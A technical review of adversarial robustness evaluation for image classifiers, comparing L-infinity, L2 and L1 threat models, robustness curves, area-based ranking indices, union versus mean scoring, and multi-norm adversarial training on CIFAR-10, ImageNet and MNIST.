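A perturbation's L2 norm is always at least as large as its L-infinity norm, because the sum of squares includes the square of the largest single change. Under an L-infinity limit ε, the L2 norm is greatest when all d values change by exactly ε. The squares then add up to dε², so the L2 norm is ε√d. Göpfert, Göpfert and Hammer (2019) point out in *Adversarial Robustness Curves* that such bounds cannot be tightened. A change to one value has the same size under both norms, and a change that moves every value equally reaches the upper bound.

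The table applies this to the customary limits.

| | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet at 224 × 224 |
|---|---|---|
| Input values (d) | 3,072 | 150,528 |
| √d | 55.4 | 388 |
| Customary L-infinity limit | 8/255 | 4/255 |
| Greatest L2 length within that limit | 1.74 | 6.09 |
| Common L2 limit | 0.5 | 3.0 |
| Largest L-infinity limit that fits inside it | 2.3/255 | 2.0/255 |

On both datasets, each limit allows some perturbations that the other forbids. On CIFAR-10, an attacker with an L-infinity limit may move every value by 8/255, which gives a perturbation with an L2 norm about three and a half times the L2 limit. An attacker with an L2 limit may move one value by 0.5, which is 16 times the L-infinity limit. On ImageNet, the L2 limit allows an attacker to change nine values from 0 to 1. In general, the two limits overlap in this way whenever the L2 limit lies between ε and ε√d, where ε is the L-infinity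 limit and d is the number of values in the image.

A guarantee under one norm still implies a limited guarantee under another. If a classifier labels a CIFAR-10 image correctly under every L2 change up to 0.5, it also labels it correctly under every L-infinity change up to 2.3/255. If it withstands every L-infinity change up to 8/255, it also withstands every L2 change up to 8/255, which is about 0.03. Göpfert and colleagues conclude that robustness under L-infinity is sufficient for robustness under the other norms. This is correct when ε is the same number for both norms, but the customary L2 limit of 0.5 is about 16 times as large as 8/255.

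The conversion also depends on the resolution. Doubling the width and height of an image doubles √d, so a fixed L-infinity limit allows twice the L2 length. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (Dong, Fu and colleagues, 2019) avoids part of this problem by dividing the L2 norm by √d, which gives the root-mean-square change per value. On this measure, its ImageNet limit is about 8/255, four times the common limit of 2.0/255. Two papers can therefore both report "L2 robustness on ImageNet" for very different tasks.

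Results for two norms together give a stronger guarantee for a norm between them. *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single $l_p$-Threat Models via Quick Fine-Tuning* (Croce and Hein, 2021) considers a CIFAR-10 classifier that withstands L-infinity changes up to 8/255 and L1 changes up to 12. Such a classifier must also withstand L2 changes up to about 0.22, which is less than half of the customary 0.5. If the classifier is linear, the guarantee rises to about 0.6, because a linear classifier that withstands both sets of changes also withstands every weighted average of them. In the paper's experiments, deep networks roughly followed the linear prediction, though this is not guaranteed.

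### Measured transfer between norms

Adversarial training for one norm usually gives some robustness under another, but the amount varies greatly. The cleanest evidence comes from networks that differ only in the norm used for training. Croce and Hein trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and another small network on MNIST's handwritten digits, separately for each norm. They also tested two ResNet-50 networks for ImageNet, both from the same research group. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, ran AutoAttack on two more ResNet-18 networks that Rade and a co-author had trained on CIFAR-10.

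| Networks | Trained for | Accuracy under L-infinity | Accuracy under L2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Croce and Hein | L-infinity | 48.1% | 59.7% |
| | L2 | 27.3% | 68.7% |
| CIFAR-10, Rade | L-infinity | 57.6% | 65.7% |
| | L2 | 44.1% | 77.1% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | L-infinity | 29.8% | 17.7% |
| | L2 | 25.0% | 40.5% |
| MNIST | L-infinity | 90.0% | 8.4% |
| | L2 | 0.0% | 70.7% |

The limits are the customary ones on CIFAR-10, 4/255 and 2.0 on ImageNet, and 0.3 and 2.0 on MNIST.

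In each pair, the network trained for a norm does best under that norm. Of Rade's two networks, the one trained for L-infinity leads by 13.5 points under L-infinity and the other leads by 11.4 points under L2, so which is more robust depends on the norm. Both are still substantially robust under the norm they were not trained for, whereas an ordinarily trained ResNet-18 scored 0.0% in both of Croce and Hein's CIFAR-10 tests.

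The figures are comparable between models in the same column, but not across a row. Rade's L-infinity network scores higher under L2 than under the norm it was trained for, but only because an L2 limit of 0.5 is an easier test than an L-infinity limit of 8/255.

The overlap between the changes permitted under L-infinity and L2 poorly predicts how well robustness from L-infinity training transfers to L2 attacks. On CIFAR-10, where the transfer is good, at most 254 of the 3,072 values, or 8%, can reach the L-infinity limit of 8/255 before the L2 length passes 0.5. On MNIST the share is even lower, 6%, yet the transfer almost disappears. Croce and Hein add that L-infinity training on MNIST is known to mask gradients against L2 attacks, so a weak L2 test could have made the transfer look much better than it is. They ran the full AutoAttack on MNIST.

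An earlier experiment seems to show much better transfer from L2 to L-infinity. In *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) trained ResNet-50 networks on 100 ImageNet classes against five types of attack at several sizes each, and tested them against 32 attacks. The five types were L-infinity, L2, L1, attacks on the numbers that JPEG compression uses to encode an image, and elastic attacks, which bend the picture smoothly. Compared with training for L-infinity, training for L2 gave slightly lower accuracy under L-infinity attacks and higher accuracy under every other type. Kang and colleagues took this as some evidence that L2 is the better norm to train for.

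In Croce and Hein's CIFAR-10 tests, by contrast, the L2-trained network scored 21 points lower under L-infinity attacks than the L-infinity-trained one. The choice of perturbation sizes probably explains much of the difference between the studies. Kang and colleagues compared each L-infinity limit with an L2 limit about 77% of the greatest L2 length that the L-infinity limit allows. With the customary CIFAR-10 limits, the figure is 29%. The ImageNet ResNet-50 in the table was trained with an L2 limit of 3.0, or 49% of the greatest length, and scored about five points below its L-infinity counterpart. The gap thus narrowed as the L2 limit grew relative to the L-infinity limit, although these experiments also differ in their data, networks and attacks.

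Training against one type of change can also make a model less accurate against others. When Kang and colleagues trained against large elastic attacks, accuracy generally rose against such attacks but fell against all the others.

A short period of extra training can raise a network's robustness under one norm and lower it under another. Croce and Hein trained a very large L-infinity-robust CIFAR-10 network for L2 robustness for three more passes over the data. Its accuracy under L2 attacks rose from 66.9% to 80.0%, close to the 81.7% of a network of the same design trained for L2 from the start, while its accuracy under L-infinity attacks fell from 65.6% to 47.4%. Retraining the L2 network for L-infinity raised its L-infinity accuracy from 43.1% to 58.5% and lowered its L2 accuracy from 81.7% to 73.5%. Measuring only the norm that improved can therefore miss a larger loss under another.

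### Equal under one norm, far apart under another

Transfer also depends on the design of the network, especially on ImageNet. Croce and Hein tested a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer (which processes an image as a sequence of patches), both trained by another group for L-infinity. Under an L-infinity limit of 4/255, the ResNet-50 scored 36.7% and the transformer scored 35.6%. Under an L2 limit of 2.0, the ResNet-50 scored only 15.6%, while the transformer scored 40.1%.

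Even changing only the first layer of a network can greatly raise L2 accuracy while barely affecting L-infinity accuracy. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, Singh, Croce and Hein (2023) modified ConvNeXt, a modern relative of ResNet whose first layer cuts the image into separate squares of 4 by 4 pixels. They replaced that layer with two layers of filters that slide over overlapping windows of 3 by 3 pixels, and trained both versions for L-infinity in the same way. L-infinity accuracy rose from 37.1% to 37.6%, and L2 accuracy at a limit of 2.0 rose from 28.9% to 40.2%. Singh and colleagues do not know why the L2 gain was so much larger.

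They also found that, for the ConvNeXt with its original first layer, stronger random alterations of the training images raised accuracy under L-infinity attacks by 4.9 points but lowered it under L2 attacks by 4.3 points. Someone who tuned the training on L-infinity alone would have adopted the change without noticing the drop in L2 accuracy.

Scionis and colleagues report similar contrasts. Two ImageNet models scored 45.2% and 46.0% at an L-infinity limit of 4/255, but 6.5% and 27.5% at an L2 limit of 3.0. A third, by Salman and colleagues, scored 39.1% under L-infinity and only 2.2% under L2. That is almost no L2 robustness, but the result depends partly on the perturbation limit. At an L2 limit of 2.0, Singh and colleagues measured 18.9% and 22.1% for two networks by Salman and colleagues.

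### Robust accuracy as a curve

The obvious way to avoid the choice of a size is to plot robust accuracy against all of them. Göpfert and colleagues proposed such robustness curves as a replacement for results at single sizes. (They plot the error, so their curves rise where the ones here fall.) Let dᵢ be the size of the smallest change that makes a classifier mislabel image i, with dᵢ = 0 if it already gets the unmodified image wrong. The curve is

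$$\rho(\varepsilon)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\{d_i>\varepsilon\}$$

At ε = 0, robust accuracy equals clean accuracy. As ε grows, robust accuracy never rises, and it drops by 1/n, where n is the number of test images, each time ε passes the distance from another image to its nearest adversarial example. A result at 8/255 gives robust accuracy at one value of ε.

Suppose two models have the following smallest distances on five images, in steps of 1/255:

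| | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 | Image 4 | Image 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0 | 2 | 3 | 7 | 12 |
| Model B | 0 | 5 | 6 | 6 | 7 |

Models A and B each classify four of five unperturbed images correctly, a clean accuracy of 80%. At a perturbation size of 4/255, A is right on two images and B on four, so B leads by 80% to 40%. At 8/255, A is still right on one image and B on none, so A leads by 20% to 0%. The accuracy curves cross because the smallest perturbations that cause errors are similar in size across B's images but vary more across A's.

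Two kinds of attack can estimate the curve. A minimum-distance attack, such as FAB in AutoAttack, looks for the smallest harmful change to each image, so a single run gives a point for every ε. An ordinary attack with a fixed limit can estimate the size of that change by binary search, as Dong and colleagues describe. If the attack succeeds at 16/255, the evaluator tries 8/255, then 4/255 if that succeeds or 12/255 if it fails. Two more rounds give the size to within 1/255.

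Scionis and colleagues turned Auto-PGD, the main component of AutoAttack, into a minimum-distance attack. For each image, the attack starts with a rough estimate of the distance at which the label will change. It then lowers the perturbation limit whenever it finds an adversarial example and raises it whenever it fails, making smaller adjustments as the run goes on.

Because an attack may miss the smallest change, the whole estimated curve is an upper bound, like accuracy under attack at a single size.

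Changing the norm can alter the shape of the curve. For a linear classifier with weights w, though, it only stretches the curve, because every image's L2 distance from the boundary between the classes is its L-infinity distance multiplied by the same factor, ‖w‖₁/‖w‖₂. This factor differs between classifiers, from 1 if only one weight is nonzero to √d if all d weights have the same size. *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* (Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert, 2020) gives an example of two linear classifiers whose curves cross under L2 but not under L-infinity.

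When the decision boundary is curved, the conversion factor between the norms varies from image to image. Göpfert and colleagues place points at an L2 distance of exactly 1 from a parabola, so all of them fail at the same L2 perturbation size and the accuracy curve drops in a single step. Their L-infinity distances differ, so the curve for that norm drops in several steps. For a neural network, no fixed factor converts one norm's results into the other's, even with a complete curve for one of them.

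### Why and where curves cross

Differences in clean accuracy are a simple cause. A model that is better on clean images starts higher, and if it is less robust its curve must cut through the other model's on the way down. Singh and colleagues measured a large ConvNeXt, trained for 4/255, at several L-infinity sizes:

| Size | 0 (clean) | 2/255 | 4/255 | 6/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 75.9% | 66.9% | 56.1% | 43.8% | 30.4% |

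A network of this design that was trained further for a limit of 8/255 reached 33.2% accuracy at that size, but only 71.7% on clean images. The two networks' accuracy curves must cross somewhere between 0 and 8/255.

The perturbation size used in training is another cause. Adversarial training teaches a model to withstand every change within a set limit, but not larger ones. Risse and colleagues warn that a method can score well by moving the decision boundary just past the tested size. For networks trained with a limit of 0.1 on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a similar dataset of clothing, the curves change slope at about 0.1. Risse and colleagues suggest this may be a sign of overfitting to the training limit, which a test at 0.1 alone could not reveal.

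Another comparison used small CIFAR-10 networks trained with four defences. These include provable training, which lowers a guaranteed bound on the loss, and two versions of margin training, which pushes the decision boundary away from the training images. One version adds adversarial training, and the other is meant to cover all norms.

| L-infinity size | Adversarial training | Provable training | Margin and adversarial training | Margin training for all norms |
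|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 62% | 57% | 58% | 46% |
| 4/255 | 32% | 43% | 37% | 26% |
| 8/255 | 8% | 27% | 16% | 9% |

Adversarial training has the best result at 1/255 and the worst at 8/255. All these sizes are within the range that papers on CIFAR-10 commonly use, so an author could choose a size that favours almost any of these methods except the last.

Risse and colleagues prove that the robustness curves of two classifiers can cross any number of times. For any two finite lists of perturbation sizes with no size in common, there is a dataset and a pair of classifiers such that the first classifier is more robust at every size in one list and the second at every size in the other. In the proof, the data lie on a line and each classifier has one boundary. Some points lie near one boundary and some near the other, at distances chosen so that the two curves drop alternately. This rules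 out any general method of inferring a ranking at one size from rankings at others. It does not show how often the ranking of real models changes with perturbation size.

The ranking of two defences can reverse at perturbation sizes far from those that matter. Dong and colleagues compared ordinary adversarial training with its variant TRADES. Ordinary adversarial training was more accurate on clean images (87.3% to 84.9%), TRADES was more accurate at a perturbation size of 0.05, and ordinary adversarial training was more accurate again at 0.15. But 0.15 is about 38/255, nearly five times the customary limit of 8/255. At that limit, under an iterative attack similar to PGD, TRADES led by 56.8% to 48.3%, so the reversal at 0.15 is a weak reason to reject TRADES for a threat model of 8/255.

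### Attack and defence frontiers

Scionis and colleagues ran the largest recent study of these curves, testing 30 defended models, 20 for CIFAR-10 and 10 for ImageNet. They used 1,000 images per test and measured each model under L-infinity, L2, L1 and L0, which counts how many input values have changed.

The attack frontier is a curve built from the results of seven minimum-distance attacks, though not every attack works for every norm. Some runs targeted particular wrong classes, and some started from random points. For each image and model, the curve uses the smallest distance that any run found. It therefore gives the tightest upper bound on the model's robustness available from these attacks.

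Running the whole collection takes a lot of computation, so Scionis and colleagues built combinations of attacks that need less and still come close to the frontier. They measured computation in queries, where one query is one forward pass through the network to compute scores or one backward pass to compute gradients. Starting with no attacks, they repeatedly gave more queries to whichever attack moved the combined curve furthest towards the frontier per added query, stopping at limits of 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 queries per image. They chose the combinations using 17 models and tested them on the other 13, where they came almost as close to the frontier.

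At the usual perturbation sizes, L2 accuracies on the 13 held-out models were on average 1.5 points lower under the 12,000-query combination than under AutoAttack, and never higher. The largest gap was on an ImageNet model, with 15.5% accuracy under the combination and 20.3% under AutoAttack. AutoAttack's L2 accuracies for ImageNet models trained for L-infinity can therefore be several points too high. Under L-infinity, AutoAttack was stronger by 0.2 points on average. This is expected, because AutoAttack uses all its computation on one perturbation size, while the combination is designed to cover the whole curve of accuracy against size.

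Scionis and colleagues ranked the models by AutoAttack accuracy at ten perturbation sizes. Under L2 on CIFAR-10, 17 of the 20 models moved by at least five places. Under L-infinity on ImageNet, all ten moved by at least two. These counts overstate how unstable the rankings are in practice. Models have similar accuracy at very small sizes, where all are near their clean accuracy, and at very large ones, where all are near zero. At those sizes, a difference of one point, or ten images out of 1,000, can move a model several places.

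Under L-infinity, Scionis and colleagues found only one pair of models whose order changed solely at perturbation sizes above the customary one. Much of the reordering on ImageNet must therefore involve sizes below 4/255, where clean accuracy still has a strong influence.

### An index based on area

Scionis and colleagues also propose a way to rank models without choosing a single perturbation size. For each image, they take the largest distance that any model in the pool achieves. The curve made from these distances, called the defence frontier, describes a hypothetical model that is as robust on each image as the best real model for that image. A model's Defense Optimality Index is the area under its own curve divided by the area under the defence frontier.

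The area has a simple meaning. Image i counts towards the curve until ε reaches dᵢ, so it adds a strip of length dᵢ and height 1/n. The area is therefore the average distance, and the index of a model f is

$$\text{DOI}(f)=\frac{\sum_i d_i(f)}{\sum_i \max_{g} d_i(g)}$$

where the maximum is over all models g in the pool. In the five-image example, models A and B both have distances that add up to 24. The best distances are 0, 5, 6, 7 and 12, which add up to 30, so both models score 80%. Yet one is twice as accurate at 4/255, and only the other has any robustness left at 8/255. An average cannot show this, and a few images with very large distances can raise it a good deal. Scionis and colleagues accept the point and advise users to look at the part of the curve that matters for their purpose.

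The index also depends on the pool. Suppose a third model has a distance of 10 on image 2 and does poorly on the rest. The best distances now add up to 35, and models A and B drop from 80% to 69%. A new model can rescale the scores within a norm but cannot reorder the existing models, because the index divides every model's area by the same number. Scores for different norms or from different pools are not comparable, which is why Scionis and colleagues publish a fixed pool. A stronger attack can change the models' order, because it can shorten one model's distances more than another's.

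The index sometimes reverses the ranking at a single perturbation size. On CIFAR-10 with an L2 limit of 0.5, a model by Wang and colleagues scored 71.1%, against 58.9% for one by Maini and colleagues that was trained on several norms. On the area-based index, Maini's model was slightly ahead, with 60.4 against 59.5, because it is more robust at larger perturbation sizes. The index can also separate models that look the same at one size. Two CIFAR-10 models scored 51.1% and 51.0% under L-infinity at 8/255, but 69.3 and 62.5 on the index. The reversal matters little to a user whose threat model stops at 0.5. The difference between two models that tie at 8/255 is more useful, since it may show which is more robust beyond that size.

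All the attacks behind these curves use gradients. As Scionis and colleagues acknowledge, their method cannot fairly test defences that mask gradients, so it doesn't replace Square Attack or an adaptive attack.

### One size or a whole curve

Most papers report results for few perturbation sizes. Risse and colleagues looked at 22 robustness papers from three leading conferences in 2019 and 2020. Twelve gave results for a single size, five for a few, and five for many.

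The strongest reason to fix the perturbation size is that it makes results comparable. If everyone tests at 8/255, researchers can compare a new defence with years of earlier results, and they can't pick the size that suits it. The size is also part of the threat model. A defence built for changes of up to 8/255 isn't designed to withstand changes of 38/255, so it would be odd to mark it down for failing there. Plotting accuracy across a range of sizes still leaves a judgement to make, because when two curves cross, someone has to decide which sizes matter.

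Risse and colleagues suggest using the distance between images of different classes as a guide to perturbation size. Among 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, the closest pair from different classes was 0.27 apart under L-infinity. An attacker who can move each image half that distance, about 34/255, can turn both into the same picture, which no classifier can label correctly for both. For German traffic signs, the smallest distance was only 0.07, so this becomes possible at about 9/255. A limit of 8/255 is therefore far below the threshold for CIFAR-10 but only just below the one for traffic signs. Both thresholds are upper limits, and the real ones may be much lower, because a picture may stop looking like its class long before it reaches another image in the dataset.

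The amount of computation used to be a good argument against robustness curves, which Risse and colleagues described as very demanding to compute for large networks. The gap between testing one perturbation size and estimating a whole curve has since narrowed. In tests by Scionis and colleagues, AutoAttack needed up to about 6,700 queries per image for a single L-infinity size, while their largest combination of attacks estimated the whole curve with 12,000. They also propose stopping a new model's test early if its curve after 4,000 queries is already below an established model's curve after 12,000. More queries can only lower the new model's curve, so the new model would still do worse in the full test. Both curves are still upper bounds, so a stronger attack on the established model could overturn the result.

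Robustness curves are most needed when a paper claims that one model is "more robust" than another without naming a limit, because a result at one perturbation size cannot support that claim. For a defence aimed at a stated limit, the customary size should remain the main result, with a few sizes around it as a check. Tests at 1/255, 4/255 and 8/255 were enough to expose the reversals among Risse and colleagues' networks, and took roughly three times as much computation as a single test. Models should also be checked under the other norm, because testing more L-infinity sizes would not have revealed that two ImageNet models with L-infinity accuracies of 45.2% and 46.0% differ by 21 points under L2.

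## Combining results from several attack families

When a defence does badly under a norm it was not trained for, the meaning of the result depends on what its designers claimed. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a defence meant to withstand L2 changes of up to 1.5. Adversarial examples within an L-infinity limit of 0.1 may show that it has limited practical use, but they don't break it, because its designers never claimed it would withstand them.

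A claim of general robustness can be tested in many more ways. Carlini and colleagues suggest rotating and shifting images, applying everyday corruptions to them, and adding random noise of increasing strength. They warn designers not to train on these changes directly, since the tests would then no longer measure general robustness.

Each of these tests covers one attack family, meaning one kind of change up to a stated size, such as L2 changes of up to 0.5 or rotations of up to 30 degrees. To rank models, an evaluator has to combine the results across families.

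### Mean, lowest and union scores

Suppose an evaluator tests n images against m attack families. Let sᵢⱼ equal 1 if the classifier labels image i correctly under every attack tried from family j, and 0 otherwise. Three summaries are common:

$$\text{mean}=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j}\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}s_{ij},\qquad \text{lowest}=\min_{j}\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}s_{ij},\qquad \text{union}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}\min_{j}s_{ij}$$

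The union score, or union robust accuracy, is the fraction of images that the classifier labels correctly under every attack family. AutoAttack combines its four attacks by the same rule. The table shows the summaries for two invented models on ten images.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, L-infinity | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50% |
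| Model A, L2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 80% |
| Model B, L-infinity | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| Model B, L2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 60% |

Model A has the higher mean score, 65% to 55%. The models tie at 50% on the lowest score. Model B has the higher union score, 50% to 30%. Each model withstands L-infinity attacks on five images, but model B also withstands L2 attacks on all five of its images, while model A does so on only three of its five.

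Each summary score corresponds to a different attacker. The mean is the expected accuracy against an attacker who picks a family at random. The lowest score is the accuracy against an attacker who must use one family on every image, and the union score is the accuracy against one who can choose the best family for each image. Tramèr and Boneh, in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (2019), consider the mean the clearest measure of trade-offs between families and the union the more natural one for security. This seems right, since an attacker can usually try one family after another.

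The union score can never exceed the lowest family score or the mean. An evaluator cannot calculate it from the family scores, so they have to record each family's result for every image.

Papers also use "union" inconsistently. *Generalist++* (2025) defines it as the average of the L-infinity and L2 accuracies, which would give model A 65% instead of 30%. *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (2025) avoids the confusion by reporting the average and the union in separate columns for twelve attacks.

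### Trade-offs between perturbation types

Tramèr and Boneh prove that robustness to one family of attacks can rule out robustness to another. Their proof uses an artificial task where each input has a label of +1 or −1, one strong feature and d weak features. The strong feature equals the label with a fixed probability of at least one half. Each weak feature is drawn from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of η times the label, where η = α/√d for some constant α. One weak feature is almost useless for predicting the label, but with 3,072 of them and α = 2 (so η is about 0.036), the sign of their sum matches the label about 98% of the time.

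The L-infinity attacker may change every feature by 2η, or about 0.07, which is enough to move the mean of every weak feature from η to −η but barely affects the strong one. The L1 attacker may change the features by 2 in total, which is enough to flip the strong feature from +1 to −1, but reversing all the weak ones would take about 222.

A classifier that uses only the strong feature therefore resists the L-infinity attacker and fails against the L1 attacker, and one that uses only the sum does the opposite. Combining the features doesn't help. When the L-infinity attack is applied to an input labelled +1, or the L1 attack to an input labelled −1, the weak features end up with a mean of −η and the strong feature is +1 with the same probability. The two attacked inputs have the same distribution but different labels, so any gain in accuracy on one is an equal loss on the other. Every classifier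 therefore has an error of at least 50% averaged over the two families, no better than always answering +1.

Tramèr and Boneh prove a similar result for L-infinity changes combined with small rotations and shifts. Their lower bound on the average error approaches 50% as the attacker is allowed to move the strong feature to more positions.

The proof relies on perturbation sizes just large enough to reverse each kind of feature, and on data with only two kinds. Tramèr and Boneh acknowledge that such distributions are much simpler than real data. The theorem shows that a trade-off can be unavoidable, but the size of the trade-off on photographs is a matter for experiment. They trained CIFAR-10 networks with an L-infinity limit of 4/255 and an L1 limit of 2,000/255, or about 7.8:

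| Trained on | Clean | L-infinity | L1 | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity | 92.0% | 71.0% | 16.4% | 16.4% |
| L1 | 90.8% | 53.4% | 66.2% | 53.1% |
| Both, average loss | 91.1% | 64.1% | 60.8% | 59.4% |
| Both, worst loss | 91.2% | 65.7% | 62.5% | 61.1% |

If one network matched each specialist under its own norm, and its failures under the different norms overlapped as much as possible, its union score would be 66.2%. The best network reached 61.1%, so the trade-off between norms lowered the score by about five points. On MNIST with three norms, the best union score was 52.4%, compared with the 71.8% that the specialists' scores would allow. Part of that gap came from gradient masking. The networks learned to ignore small pixel values, which protected them from L-infinity attacks but also left gradient-based L1 and L2 attacks without a useful direction during training.

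Nor is it enough to put two specialists together, since Tramèr and Boneh point out that such an ensemble may withstand neither family.

An attacker can also mix families within one image, for example by using 40% of the permitted rotation and 60% of the permitted L-infinity change. Mixing L-infinity changes with rotations and shifts lowered the accuracy of the network trained on the worst loss from its union score of 65.7% to 56.0% on CIFAR-10, and from 83.8% to 62.6% on MNIST. Mixing L-infinity and L1 changes on CIFAR-10 lowered it only from 61.1% to 58.0%. A union score therefore does not cover an attacker who combines families, especially when the families change the image in very different ways.

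### Training on several norms

The two training methods in the table extend ordinary adversarial training. If Sⱼ is the set of changes that family j allows, the defender chooses the weights θ to minimise one of these losses, averaged over the training images:

$$\text{average: }\;\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j}\max_{\delta\in S_j}L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\qquad\qquad \text{worst case: }\;\max_{j}\max_{\delta\in S_j}L(\theta,x+\delta,y)$$

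Worst-case and average training both need an attack from every family on every image, so training on three norms takes about three times as much computation as training on one. Stochastic adversarial training reduces this by picking one norm at random for each batch. In *RAMP*, Jiang and Singh (2024) note that worst-case training usually gives good union scores but lowers clean accuracy, while average training keeps clean accuracy higher but gives lower union scores.

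Maini, Wong and Kolter (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, object that each of these attacks searches within its own norm and ignores the changes that the others allow. Their method, multi steepest descent, builds a single attack from all three norms. Each iteration has three parts:

1. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current image.
2. From that image, take one step under each norm and project the result onto that norm's limit. This gives three candidates.
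3. Compute the loss of each candidate and continue from the one with the highest loss.

Multi steepest descent can switch norms between iterations. It needs only one gradient per iteration, so training takes about twice as much computation as for a single norm. On CIFAR-10, with perturbation limits of 0.03 under L-infinity, 0.5 under L2 and 12 under L1, it reached a union score of 47.0%, compared with 40.6% for average training and 34.9% for worst-case training. On MNIST it also scored highest, at 58.4%, but worst-case training (42.1%) beat average training (34.9%).

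Croce and Hein later compared the methods again on a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10, with nearly the same limits. They included their own method, extreme norms adversarial training (E-AT).

| Training | Clean | L-infinity | L2 | L1 | Mean | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity only | 84.0% | 48.1% | 59.7% | 6.3% | 38.0% | 6.3% |
| L2 only | 88.9% | 27.3% | 68.7% | 25.3% | 40.5% | 20.9% |
| L1 only | 85.9% | 22.1% | 64.9% | 59.5% | 48.8% | 22.1% |
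| Random norm | 83.9% | 40.7% | 68.0% | 54.0% | 54.2% | 40.4% |
| Average loss | 84.6% | 40.8% | 68.4% | 52.1% | 53.8% | 40.1% |
| Worst-case loss | 80.4% | 45.7% | 66.0% | 48.6% | 53.4% | 44.0% |
| Multi steepest descent | 81.1% | 44.9% | 65.9% | 49.5% | 53.4% | 43.9% |
| Extreme norms | 81.9% | 43.0% | 66.4% | 53.0% | 54.2% | 42.4% |

Here the mean and the union rank real methods differently. Training on a random norm scores 0.8 points higher than worst-case training on the mean but 3.6 points lower on the union. Its mean is higher because it is more accurate against L2 and L1 attacks, but L-infinity attacks alone defeat it on nearly 60% of the images, which limits its union accuracy.

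The advantage of multi steepest descent over worst-case training has also disappeared. A likely reason is that the L1 attack used in training has improved. The network that Maini and colleagues trained only on L1 kept 7.9% accuracy under L1 attacks, while Croce and Hein's kept 59.5%. Worst-case training depends on each separate attack being strong, so it probably gained most from the better L1 attack.

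E-AT uses only the two extreme norms, L1 and L-infinity, because a network that withstands both should also withstand most L2 changes of the usual size. Each batch uses one of the two attacks. The probability of choosing an attack is the network's current error rate under it divided by the sum of both error rates. If the network fails on 60% of images under L-infinity and 30% under L1, about two batches in three use L-infinity. One pass over the data took 160 seconds, compared with 151 for L-infinity alone, 306 for multi steepest descent and 466 for worst-case training.

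This made it practical to adapt large networks that others had trained for one norm. Croce and Hein made three passes over the CIFAR-10 data and one over ImageNet, where the limits were 4/255, 2.0 and 255. XCiT-S in the table is a small vision transformer.

| Network trained for L-infinity | | L-infinity | L2 | L1 | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-70-16 | before | 65.6% | 66.9% | 8.1% | 8.1% |
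| | after | 54.3% | 78.2% | 58.3% | 51.2% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | before | 29.8% | 17.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| | after | 27.3% | 41.1% | 24.0% | 21.7% |
| ImageNet, XCiT-S | before | 41.7% | 45.3% | 2.7% | 2.7% |
| | after | 36.4% | 51.3% | 28.4% | 26.7% |

With the extra training, the large CIFAR-10 network lost 11 points under L-infinity attacks but gained 43 on the union, so testing only L-infinity would have made the training look harmful.

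Jiang and Singh tried to reduce this loss. Their method, RAMP, finds the training images that the network still labels correctly under one norm's attack, and penalises differences between the network's outputs on those images under the two norms' attacks. It also mixes in parts of the weight updates that ordinary training would make, to protect clean accuracy. RAMP raised the best union score after extra training to 53.3% on CIFAR-10 and 29.1% on ImageNet. A ResNet-18 trained from scratch with RAMP reached 44.6%, only slightly more than the 44.0% that Croce and Hein measured for worst-case training.

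More recent methods have also raised union scores by only a few points at a time. *Robust CurveMoE* (2026) trains a mixture of experts, a network that sends each input to some of its subnetworks. It reports union scores of 18.2% on CIFAR-100 and 39.7% on 100 classes of ImageNet, compared with 15.2% and 35.8% for multi steepest descent. *S2O* (2026) extends RAMP with a penalty based on the statistics of the network's weights and reports the best union scores so far for its setting.

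### MultiRobustBench

Three norms are still a narrow selection of the changes an attacker could make. Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2023), in *MultiRobustBench*, tested 16 defended CIFAR-10 models against nine attack types at 20 strengths each, or 180 attacks per model. Besides L1, L2 and L-infinity, the types include:

- colour shifts;
- two attacks that move pixels around, one of them elastic;
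- two attacks on the JPEG encoding;
- attacks limited by LPIPS, a measure of visual difference that compares the internal values of a neural network for two images.

None of the 16 models had trained on all nine types.

Some of these attacks are much harder to withstand than others, so Dai and colleagues divide a model's accuracy under each attack by that of a ResNet-18 trained specifically against that attack, and multiply by 100. The average score is the mean of these ratios over all attacks, and the worst-case score is the lowest ratio.

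The best average score was 67.8 and the best worst-case score was 3.3. Since the specialist's accuracy cannot exceed 100%, a ratio of 3.3 means the model labelled at most 3.3% of the images correctly under its worst attack, compared with 10% for random guessing on CIFAR-10. The worst-case score is the lowest score over families rather than a union score, and a union score over all 180 attacks could not be higher.

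The worst-case result is partly due to the attack sizes tested. The L-infinity attacks go up to about 0.1, three times the customary 8/255, and the L2 attacks go up to 2.5, five times the customary 0.5. No model in the benchmark was robust over this whole range, but some might fail less badly at the sizes their designers intended.

The average scores are more useful for comparing methods. The top model, trained on three norms with extra data, scored 67.8. Without the extra data, the same method scored 63.5. A model trained only on L2 changes, but with a million synthetic images, scored 65.4. For these models, more data mattered about as much as more norms. In a separate experiment on networks trained against LPIPS attacks, synthetic images raised the average score but left the worst-case score about the same.

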